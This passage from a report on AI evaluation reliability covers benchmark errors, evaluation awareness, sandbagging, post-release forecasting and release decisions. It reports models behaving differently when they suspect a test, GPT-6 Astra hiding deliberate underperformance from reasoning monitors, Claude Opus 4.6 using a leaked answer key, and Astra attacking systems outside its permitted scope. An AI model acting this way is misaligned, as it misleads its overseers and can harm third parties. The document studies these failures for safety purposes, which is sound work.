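AI evaluation is starting to build its own record of past errors. People had screened the 500 coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified for faults. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is at least 16% of the benchmark. By comparison, sampling error for a model that scores 80% on 500 tasks gives a 95% interval of about ±3.5 points.

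OpenAI chose the tasks for its audit because models often failed them, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the other 362 tasks, though some of those may also have faults. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which pushes scores in the opposite direction from the faults. The two errors may not cancel out. OpenAI has also reported faults in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind.

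FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems created by Epoch AI. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version that fixed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. If the official answer to a problem is wrong, a model that solves it correctly gets no credit, however many times the evaluator repeats the question.

Smaller corrections can also exceed the stated margins of error. When Singapore's institute fixed its program, its arithmetic score for Llama-3.1 rose by 6.3 points, while the American team's margin of error on the same test was half a point. When METR corrected its statistical model, some time horizons fell by up to 20%.

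These cases don't show how often AI tests are wrong. People audit a benchmark when they already suspect a problem, so the known cases probably overstate the typical error. But faults in a private test of biological or hacking ability are more likely to go unnoticed, because only a few people may ever see it, whereas thousands could inspect SWE-bench Verified. Nobody appears to have calculated a surprise index for AI evaluations.

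### Widening the interval

If the stated uncertainties in a field have usually been too small, an evaluator can widen new ones to match. Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe a method that assumes the true standard deviation is *t* times the stated one, where *t* is at least 1 and varies from one measurement to the next. A parameter *u*, estimated from past errors, sets how far *t* tends to exceed 1. When *u* is zero, the stated uncertainty is right. When *u* is 1, which fits the record for physical measurements, the chance of an error larger than two stated standard deviations rises from 5% to about 25%. For forecasts of population and energy use, *u* is about 3 and the chance is almost one half.

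Under these assumptions, a true 95% interval is about twice as wide as the stated one for physical measurements and about four times as wide for the forecasts. The right multiplier for AI tests is unknown, and it probably differs between simple question-and-answer tests and long agent tasks, which have more parts that can go wrong.

When evaluators have several results for the same quantity, they can calculate the multiplier from how much the results disagree. The Particle Data Group, which compiles the accepted properties of subatomic particles, multiplies its uncertainties by a scale factor when measurements conflict. Suppose three evaluators report 60%, 66% and 72%, each with a standard error of 2 points. The average is 66%, with a standard error of 1.2 points by the usual formula. But the results are three times as scattered as their stated errors imply, so a scale factor of 3 raises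 the standard error to about 3.5 points. *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016) quotes the group's remark that the factor sometimes becomes large around the time a value jumps. The factor can increase only after a conflicting result arrives, so it can't help an evaluator who has only one result.

Physicists have disagreed about whether to widen intervals at all. In the debate that Grégis describes, one side wanted uncertainties large enough to be safe, while the other preferred narrower ones and relied on later work to find and correct the errors. Narrow intervals help science because they make a conflict with the next measurement obvious, so someone will look for the cause. That argument is much weaker for a release decision, because people may use the model to do harm before a later test exposes the error.

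Forecasters can learn to state their uncertainty accurately. Hammitt and Shlyakhter give the example of meteorologists, who make many similar forecasts and quickly find out whether each was right. Someone who tests whether a model can help with biological weapons may wait years to find out whether their conclusion was right, or may never find out.

Widening a published margin of error can still leave it too narrow if it omits a large source of error. Quadrupling the margin on Claude Opus 4.6's Terminal-Bench score in Claude Code would raise the upper limit only to about 70%, still ten points below the model's score in ForgeCode.

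## Does a precise result measure the risk it is meant to measure?

A margin of error describes how far a score might be off. A release decision depends on what people could do with the released model and how it will behave outside testing, and a precise score can be misleading about both. The evaluators may not have brought out everything the model can do, or the model may have detected the test and behaved differently. The developer may also release a different system from the one tested, and real use may be very different from the test tasks.

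### Why success proves more than failure

UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

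Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply a true success rate of at least 78% on this network, by the same calculation that applies to a safety record with no failures. UK AISI still described the results as a minimum, because the models might have done better with a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human helper.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains why evaluations give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. Completing a task shows that a model can do at least that much, but a model that fails might have succeeded in a better scaffold or after further training, and nobody has a principled way to tell whether an evaluator has drawn out the model's best performance.

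In an older example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one common kind of software flaw on CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tasks. When Google's Project Naptime gave the same model a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% over several. Repeating the original test would only have confirmed the 5% figure, without showing how much better the model could do with a different scaffold.

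A time limit can hide ability in the same way. GPT-6 Astra's median time to solve Zero Energy was 42.6 hours, so a 40-hour limit would have turned at least half of its successes into failures. UK AISI found that raising the cap on computing power changes how capable agents appear and how fast the field seems to be advancing.

A lower bound can also be too high, because the model may have succeeded at an easier task than the evaluator intended. A misconfigured router in Zero Energy let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines, so their successes show what they can do from that easier starting point. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that its questions came from BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found the answer key and used it. Anthropic found 11 unintended solutions in one version of the test and reran those problems with the leaks blocked.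 Eight answers were still correct, and the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

### When failure can still set a limit

A developer worried about misuse needs to know what attackers could get out of a model, not the most it could ever do. If evaluators have searched harder and more skilfully than any attacker will, their failure to find a dangerous capability is informative. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle. Evaluators can work with a version that has had no safety training, or train the model specifically for the dangerous task, and most attackers can't do either. But this advantage disappears if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or the developer publishes them. Evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, but they may not outdo a government with its own specialists.

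UK AISI is more hopeful about such arguments. In 2024 it published a template for showing that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. This would be one part of a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe.

Developers can also leave a safety margin by acting well before a model's score reaches the dangerous level, but it is hard to decide how large the margin should be. Claude Opus 4.6's odds of success on Terminal-Bench were roughly three times as high with its best scaffold as with its worst. If an evaluator in 2024 had allowed for a threefold increase in GPT-4 Turbo's odds, they would have set an upper limit of about 14% based on its 5% result, but the new scaffold raised the odds more than fortyfold.

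Many safety frameworks also assume that a model will show some weaker, related ability before it becomes dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap between the two may be smaller than expected, or that one improvement may bring both abilities at once. Allowing a margin makes the result more useful when a model fails a test, but the size of that margin depends on past surprises in other tests, which may not be a guide to the next one.

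None of this helps much if the worry is a misaligned model acting on its own. Such a model might use abilities that no human evaluator had brought out, so it would not be enough for evaluators to outperform human attackers.

OpenAI acted without an upper bound in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out that the forthcoming Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Astra's successes settled the question. OpenAI reports that the model built a complete attack that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer, and that it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to take full control of it. If Astra had failed at both, OpenAI still could not have ruled out the Critical level.

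### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers measure it in several ways, and the results differ widely. They can look for remarks about testing in the model's written reasoning, or show a transcript to a fresh copy of the model and ask whether it comes from a test. They can also examine the model's internal activity for signs of awareness that do not appear in what it writes.

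Apollo Research (2025), which tests models for deception, used the first two methods on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In many scenarios the model mentioned being tested, and it almost always identified an alignment test when Apollo showed it a transcript. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI, gives more recent figures. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects others from Anthropic's publications, and *Evaluation Awareness* summarises the system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

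| Measure | Model | In tests | In ordinary use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy classifies the transcript as a test | GPT-5.2 | 98.9% to 100% | 5.4% | Williams and colleagues |
| The model writes that it is in an alignment test | GPT-5.2 | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% | Williams and colleagues |
| The model reasons about how someone grades or monitors it | GPT-5.2 | 62% to 76% in alignment tests | 0.12% | Williams and colleagues |
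| The model writes that it suspects a test | Claude Opus 4.7 | About 9% in one alignment test | Not given | Vishwarupe and colleagues |
| Internal activity suggests recognition | A Claude model | 26% on SWE-bench Verified, 16% on a destructive-coding test | Under 1% | Vishwarupe and colleagues |
| Internal activity suggests recognition | Claude Mythos Preview | About 29% in the main behaviour tests | Not given | *Evaluation Awareness* |

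The near-100% figures measure whether GPT-5.2 can tell a test from real use when asked, but it may not consider the question while working. The figures for written remarks have the opposite weakness, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned testing less often than Opus 4.5, but Anthropic warned that the newer model can often tell tests from real use without saying so, in a passage quoted in Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. According to Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 mentioned testing in writing more often than other recent models, while the company's automated auditing tool, Petri, showed a decrease. Anthropic believes the Petri result is wrong.

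A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does, and there is experimental evidence that it can. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe work by OpenAI and Apollo in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested made covert misbehaviour more common, while adding such reasoning made it less common.

At least one outside evaluator has declined to draw a conclusion for this reason. Anthropic gave Apollo an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. According to the system card, as quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Reporting only "no egregious misalignment" would have been accurate, but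 it would have reassured readers far more than the evidence justified.

### How far recognition could distort a result

Suppose that a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test and normally the rest of the time. If it suspects a test in a share *s* of runs, then

observed failure rate = (1 − s) × true failure rate

If a model never fails when it suspects a test, its true failure rate is higher than the observed one. If it suspects a test in 29% of runs, the figure in the Mythos Preview card, the true rate would be about 1.4 times the observed rate, a smaller error than many in this field. At 76% it would be about four times as high, and at 99% a hundred times. Suspicion also makes a clean record less informative. If the model suspected a test in 99% of a thousand clean runs, only ten runs were informative, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to 26%.

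This calculation assumes that suspicion is equally likely in every scenario. In the Mythos Preview tests, the clear cases of written suspicion came mainly from the most extreme scenarios, such as those in which the model was told that a misaligned AI had stolen it, and from scenarios designed to look like tests. The distortion could therefore be largest in the scenarios evaluators use to look for the worst behaviour.

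Vishwarupe and colleagues call the gap the evaluation differential:

evaluation differential = rate in recognisable tests − rate in conditions like real use

In a hypothetical example, a test finds scheming in 5% of runs, and the developer's limit is 10%. If other evidence suggests that the model's scheming rate is 20 percentage points lower in tests than in real use, the estimated rate in real use is 25%, which is above the limit.

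An average score can't show whether a model behaves differently when a situation looks like a test. On an even mix of test-looking and real-looking situations, a model that misbehaves in every real-looking one and never in a test-looking one would score 50%. So would a model that misbehaves half the time in both. More runs would make the 50% more precise but wouldn't distinguish the two models.

A gap between a model's behavior in tests and in real use undermines some claims more than others. The claim that the model can do something still holds, because the model did it in the test. An estimate that it does so 5% of the time becomes weaker, and a claim that it does so less than 10% of the time may be false. An evaluator who knows the direction of the gap can still use the result as an upper or lower bound on the real rate. But measuring the gap is often hard, because it requires a realistic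 version of the same task, and some scenarios exist only as tests.

### Deliberately low scores

A model that recognises a capability test could deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. If the model did so consistently, every run would give the same low score, so the test would look very reliable. A high score can't come from sandbagging, so the problem affects only results that suggest a model is safe.

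OpenAI reports that when testers told GPT-6 Astra to underperform without alerting its monitors, it could do so. Those monitors read the model's written reasoning, and Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down anything incriminating. The result shows that Astra can hide underperformance when instructed to, but not that it held back in any real test.

Training a model on a dangerous task can make it show how well it can do that task. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work for known kinds of software flaw, where humans can supply the correct answers to train on. It can't work for attacks that no human has thought of.

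Redwood Research describes two ways to check whether an alignment test would catch a misaligned model. Researchers can find out whether the model is able to fool the test, or they can train misbehaviour into similar models and see whether the test detects it. The sandbagging results suggest that Astra would be worryingly good at fooling a test that relied only on its written reasoning. When misbehaviour is planted, the evaluator knows what the test should find, but a model that developed the behaviour by itself might hide it differently.

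### Testing one system and releasing another

Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and found so much scheming and deception that it advised against any release of that version. Anthropic later released a different version that Apollo hadn't tested, so Apollo's results didn't show how the model customers used would behave.

Evaluators sometimes deliberately change the system they test. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, UK AISI tested whether the model would attack software outside the scope of a simulated security exercise. For this test, published in September 2026, it switched off the classifiers, the filters that normally block harmful cyber activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which spreads harmful code through software that others rely on,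 in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, though GPT-5.5 faced a smaller set of tests, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

Astra often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated. UK AISI then rewrote the instructions to put everything except the listed local systems off limits, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

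The 29.2% rate is not an ordinary user's chance of setting off an attack. Few users put a model in a hacking exercise, and the released product has both the classifiers and a monitor for misaligned behaviour. For a user who did run the same exercise, the risk would depend on how well those protections work. If they stopped 90% of the attacks, the rate would fall to 2.9%, and if they stopped 99%, to 0.3%. The test doesn't show which figure is closer, because the classifiers were off. It does show that safety in this situation depends heavily on the protections, since the model's own restraint failed in more than a quarter of runs.

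Astra may also have noticed that the environment was simulated, which UK AISI calls the main limitation. A model that suspects it is being tested might be more careful, or it might attack more freely because it thinks nobody will be harmed.

Models have also overstepped outside simulations. OpenAI describes an earlier UK AISI exercise with live internet access in which investigators identified 19 events, two involving Sol and the rest involving another company's models. An OpenAI agent also broke into an Australian government statistics portal. These incidents can't be converted into a rate to compare with 29.2% without knowing how many runs finished without incident.

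OpenAI's own test ranked the same two models in the opposite order. It simulated 54,218 coding tasks of the kind OpenAI staff give to Codex, the company's coding agent. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for serious misaligned behaviour from Astra and 73 from Sol. A difference that large would hardly ever arise by chance, so more runs of either test wouldn't resolve the conflict.

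Both rankings may be right. Astra could behave better in everyday coding and worse in a hacking exercise, in which case a software company should give more weight to OpenAI's figures and a security firm to UK AISI's. Alternatively, if the flags depended partly on the models' written reasoning, Astra may have received fewer flags because its reasoning reveals less.

### The released system needs its own test

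Testing a model only in its released form can also understate the risk, because attackers may get past the safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that developers should test models with and without safeguards. They gave four older models questions about dangerous chemistry, then turned the questions into requests for help. GPT-4o and o1 each answered 70% to 75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Judged on knowledge alone, the two would have seemed equally dangerous. On compliance alone, o1 would have seemed similar to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored only 45% on knowledge and so would be less useful to someone who got past its refusals.

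The way a user reaches a model can affect its answers. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 questions about bias and safety to GPT-5.3 Instant through both the ChatGPT website and the programming interface that evaluators normally use. They asked each question three times on each route, both with and without web search. Accuracy differed by only two or three points between the website and the programming interface, but web search lowered it by up to 8 points. On one of the two benchmarks, web search also reversed which route did better. An evaluator who tested only without search would have missed these effects in any product that has search switched on.

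The result also depends on the test environment. Zero Energy had automated protection but no human defenders, no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. UK AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

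### Predictions that OpenAI checked after release

The most direct way to check whether a test predicts real behaviour is to write down a forecast before release and compare it with what happens. Williams and colleagues came close to this for GPT-5.4 and applied the same method in hindsight to three earlier OpenAI models, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

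The researchers took a random sample of conversations with an existing model, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model then wrote the next reply in each. An automated audit searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grading model counted how often each known kind occurred to forecast its rate after release. After the release, the same grader counted the same behaviours in real conversations with the new model.

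The team finalised its forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, although it had updated the method after the model's release. It made its forecasts for the earlier models in hindsight, so they are weaker evidence.

The simulation was good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Among behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was right 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that earlier models had handled badly, covered some of these behaviours. On that subset, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the usual tests were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

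Predicting the actual rate was harder. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because some misbehaviours are thousands of times more common than others, and any set of forecasts that gets those differences broadly right will have a high correlation.

A tougher test compares the simulation with the simplest forecast, that nothing will change from the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate on 11 of 20 behaviours but no better on average (p = 0.66), so the data didn't support the team's hypothesis that it would beat this forecast. It did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the 9 that changed less. A developer doesn't know before release which behaviours will change.

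The forecast was furthest off for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The simulated setup evidently differed from the real product, and sampling error was not the main cause of the gap. When the team had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations in the simulation, which removed any difference in what users were asking, most of the large errors remained. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

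### What the comparison can't check

The "real" rates in this study are also measurements, produced by the same grading model as the forecast. Comparing the two therefore won't reveal any mistake the grading model makes equally often in both. If it misses half of all lies, both rates will be half of what they should be, and the forecast will still look accurate. The rate of a typical misbehaviour also varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, though OpenAI was adjusting the product during that time.

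The conversations came from consumers who let OpenAI use their data. The sample excluded business customers, API users, Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. OpenAI also ran both the test and the check, though few others could have, since the real conversations are private. OpenAI now uses the method in its safety reviews before release.

Safety evaluations will usually miss rare disasters. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, but the study was designed to detect only kinds that occurred in at least about 0.003% of conversations.

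Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for a dangerous capability. A developer can count rude or dishonest replies in its own records, but it can't count the attacks that a model helped someone plan unless it detects them. If the number of real cases involving biological weapons stays at zero, as everyone hopes, forecasters will have almost nothing to check their predictions against.

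### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside evaluators can't use OpenAI's private records, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older ChatGPT models from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time.

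*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Forecasts this accurate could distinguish a common problem from a very rare one, but they couldn't establish whether a model met a limit of, say, one failure in 10,000. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tool use, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. Few people in 2023 asked ChatGPT to work through long tasks by itself, so conversations from that year give a new model little chance to misbehave in these ways.

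Sheahan and Carroll also had GPT-5.4 judge how 15 models from four companies responded to everyday conversations from WildChat. Eleven of the models had published results from Petri, which uses invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods ranked those models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.973). This agreement might mean that everyday conversations indicate how a model would behave when the stakes are high. The two researchers point out that Petri's overall score may instead reflect common faults, such as making things up, in which case neither ranking would be a good guide to rare and serious misbehaviour.

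Williams and colleagues are trying to extend the method to agents. Repeating an agent's work exactly would require the same files, websites and services, and letting an unreleased model use live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. They therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff working with Codex. When the imitating model could draw on the original files and past responses, a GPT-5.4 judge picked the simulated work as the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% without them. The judge couldn't tell the simulated work from the real work, but forecasts based on the simulation still need checking against what agents do after release.

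## How should a release decision use one uncertain result?

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before anyone can check a forecast against real use. It might release a dangerous model or hold back a safe one. A stricter rule makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common, so the confidence a developer needs depends on how bad each mistake would be.

### What each mistake costs

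Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, given all the evidence. Let *D* be the expected cost of releasing a dangerous model and *H* the cost of holding back a safe one. Releasing is the cheaper choice on average if

p < H / (H + D)

If releasing a dangerous model would be five times as bad as holding back a safe one, the developer should release at any *p* below 17%. If it would be twenty times as bad, the limit is 4.8%, and at a hundred times it is 1%.

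OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If a dangerous model had a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing $200 billion of damage, *D* would be $2 billion, and a delay costing $20 million would make the ratio a hundred to one. These figures are invented, and real ones would be very uncertain. Delay also hurts people other than the developer, since a model that finds software flaws can help defenders fix them.

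### How far a clean result should move belief

Suppose 200 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, a prior probability of 20%, and a test wrongly flags 5% of safe models. It will clear 760 of the 800 safe models. If its power is 36%, which was the Active Site trial's chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, it will also clear 128 of the 200 dangerous ones. About 14% of the 888 cleared models would then be dangerous. A test with 90% power would clear only 20 dangerous models, reducing that share to about 2.6%.

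Bayes's rule gives the same answers for any starting point:

odds of danger after a clean test = odds before × (1 − power) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

A clean result multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.67 on the weak test and by 0.11 on the strong one. After a clean result on the weak test, a developer that considers releasing an unsafe model five times as bad as delaying a safe one could release, but one that considers it twenty times as bad should not. A clean result on the strong test would be enough at twenty times, but not at a hundred.

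An alarm from the weak test is much more informative than a clean result. The test flags 72 dangerous models and 40 safe ones, so an alarm raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to 64%.

The 20% prior is a judgement, and people will disagree about it. Someone who starts at 50% will still be at 40% after a clean result on the weak test, while someone who starts at 2% will be at 1.4%. A clean result on the strong test would bring them to 9.5% and 0.2%. A developer should therefore write down its prior before seeing the result, so that it can't choose one afterwards to justify the decision it wanted.

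The answer also depends on what counts as dangerous. The Active Site trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds. If only an increase that large counts as dangerous, a clean result lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to about 7%, instead of to 14%.

### Two tests with the same blind spot

A second clean test with 90% power lowers the probability of danger from 2.6% to about 0.3% if the two tests miss dangerous models independently. But both might miss the same model for the same reason. The model may recognise both as tests and behave well, or both may use a token limit that cuts it off too early.

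Suppose there is a 10% chance that neither test can detect this kind of danger, so a dangerous model is just as likely to pass as a safe one. Otherwise, each test has a 90% chance of detecting a dangerous model.

| Clean results | Danger if the tests fail independently | Danger with a 10% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| One | 2.6% | 4.6% |
| Two | 0.3% | 2.7% |
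| Three | 0.03% | 2.5% |

After two clean tests, the probability of danger stays near 3%, about ten times as high as it would be if the tests were independent. More tests of the same kind could not lower it below 2.4%, because they would not help if the blind spot is real.

A weaker test with different flaws can therefore be more useful than another strong test of the same kind. If the second test had only 60% power but didn't share the first test's blind spot, two clean results would lower the probability of danger to 2.0%.

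The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines can go on sale, applies this reasoning to clinical trials. Its draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) warns that two identical trials may share a systematic bias. The FDA says two different trials may be more persuasive because an unnoticed flaw is less likely to affect both.

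### A safety margin below the threshold

Developers usually compare a score with a capability threshold instead of calculating a probability of danger. Laboratories make similar comparisons when they check a product against a specification, and they have formal rules for handling measurement error. One tool is the guard band, which *Decision Rule Guidance* (2024) defines as the interval between the specified limit and the limit used for acceptance.

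Suppose that a model counts as dangerous if its true success rate on a test is 50% or more, and that the score has a standard error of 8 points. For one-sided 95% confidence,

highest passing score = threshold − 1.645 × standard error = 50 − 13.2 = 36.8

If the limit is a 50% success rate and the standard error is 8 points, a model passes only if it scores below about 37%. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% would score that low 5% of the time. An 8-point standard error corresponds to about 39 independent runs at a 50% success rate. With 156 runs, the standard error would be 4 points, and a model could pass with a score of 43%.

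The guard band also causes many safe models to fail. A model with a true rate of 37% is well below the threshold but would fail about half the time. ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012), an international standard, calls the chance of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. Whoever sets the acceptance limit has to balance the two. UKAS's *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), a guide from Britain's laboratory accreditation service, includes rules that accept an item only if the probability of a false acceptance is below a chosen maximum. Lowering that maximum from 5% to 1% would reduce the highest passing score in the example to about 31%.

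Allowing for differences between scaffolds would widen the guard band. If the example included the 6.7-point standard deviation of Claude Opus 4.6's Terminal-Bench scores across scaffolds, the standard error would rise to 10.4 points and the passing score would fall to 33%.

A guard band for random error doesn't protect against bias. If poor elicitation lowers the measured rate by 15 percentage points, a model with a true rate of 52% will score 37% on average and pass about half the time.

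A developer could also put the guard band on the other side and treat a model as dangerous only if it scores above 63%. Scores between 37% and 63% don't settle the question at this level of confidence, so the rule determines whether the developer or the public gets the benefit of the doubt.

### Acting when danger can't be ruled out

OpenAI has several times chosen caution when the evidence was uncertain. Its system card *ChatGPT agent* treats that product, which can browse the web and use other tools, as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this and called the decision precautionary. OpenAI's *GPT-5* gives the same reason for treating that model's reasoning version as High.

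OpenAI's August announcement about Astra and the Critical level, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), was based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. As a result of the designation, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing.

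OpenAI then collected more evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but those flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. That result and the experts' findings led OpenAI to designate Astra as Critical on 1 September. OpenAI still released the model two days later, but with stronger protections because of the designation.

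The main argument for precaution is that a developer can end an unnecessary delay at any time but can't undo an attack. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI concedes that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone might make a weapon, but argues that the stakes justify acting early anyway.

Critics can object that this lets weak tests trigger expensive measures. "Cannot rule out" could describe a 1% chance of danger or a 60% chance, and the less a test can detect, the more often the phrase will apply. Suppose a model passes only if the test shows, with 95% confidence, that its success rate is below 50%. By an exact calculation, a model tested in ten runs could then succeed at most once. A model with a true success rate of 20% would fail 62% of the time, but with 156 runs it would almost always pass.

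Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. If an action is flagged, ChatGPT users may be able to review it and continue, but a task run through the API will stop.

The objection is a good reason to improve the tests, but a weak one for ignoring the danger. Restricting a model when the result is uncertain gives its developer an incentive to pay for a more precise test, whereas releasing it would let the developer benefit from testing badly.

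The developer can also match the cost of a measure to the probability of danger. Suppose a safeguard would prevent 90% of the expected harm from a dangerous model. If the probability of danger is 14%, the safeguard is worth having if the harm would cost at least eight times as much as the safeguard. At 2.6%, the harm would have to cost 43 times as much, and at 0.3%, about 400 times. Cheap measures such as extra monitoring can therefore make sense on weak evidence, while a long delay needs a higher probability of danger or a larger possible harm.

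Astra's later results supported OpenAI's early warning, but one correct warning doesn't show how often such warnings are right. Some warnings may never be clearly confirmed or refuted. If nobody uses ChatGPT agent to make a weapon, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may never have been capable enough to help.

### Adding up the doubts in a safety case

Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reports Lawrence Chan of METR saying that AI companies once implicitly treated low test scores as evidence of safety, since a model that fails a biology quiz could hardly help build a weapon. A developer can't use that argument for a model like Astra, which has already shown the dangerous ability. It has to argue instead that its safeguards will hold, which usually takes several kinds of evidence.

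A safety case organises this evidence by dividing a main claim into smaller claims, each with its own support. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied a published template for cyber misuse. It includes the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. For that to be true, monitoring must detect the attack within one day, the developer must revise the safety case within five more, and the shutdown must take at most one more day.

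The argument also relies on four linking assumptions, for example that the evidence really supports the claim attached to it. That makes seven components, all of which have to hold. If they are independent, the probabilities multiply:

confidence in the claim = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

Overall confidence of 95% across seven components requires about 99.3% confidence in each, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each component, overall confidence would be only about 70%.

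A more cautious method adds up the doubts. Seven doubts of 5% make 35%, so confidence is at least 65%. Barrett and colleagues say both methods assume independence, but this one doesn't need to, because the chance that at least one component fails can't exceed the sum of the components' separate chances of failing.

A one-off test can use up much of the doubt that a release decision allows. If a safety case depends on a test that leaves a 14% chance of danger, confidence in the case can't exceed 86%, however good the rest of the evidence is. If the decision allows a 5% chance of danger, a test that leaves 2.6% uses up more than half of it.

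Separate arguments for the same claim can increase confidence, though, as with tests, a shared weakness reduces the benefit. When a claim depends on a chain in which every component has to hold, shared causes of failure make the whole chain more likely to hold, because the same number of failures falls in fewer cases.

These totals can be misleading. Splitting an argument into more steps makes it easier to check, but any doubt about a new step lowers the calculated confidence. A developer could report higher confidence by leaving an assumption unstated. Barrett and colleagues also had AI models act as a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities. They value the method because others can reproduce it, but a panel can give the same wrong estimate every time.

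A safety case should state the largest remaining doubts along with any overall number. Barrett and colleagues recommend that people outside the company look for flaws, since those who build a safety case usually want it to succeed. They cite an outside review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system. Under the method they use, the main claim counts as unsupported until someone has resolved each serious doubt or explicitly accepted the remaining risk.

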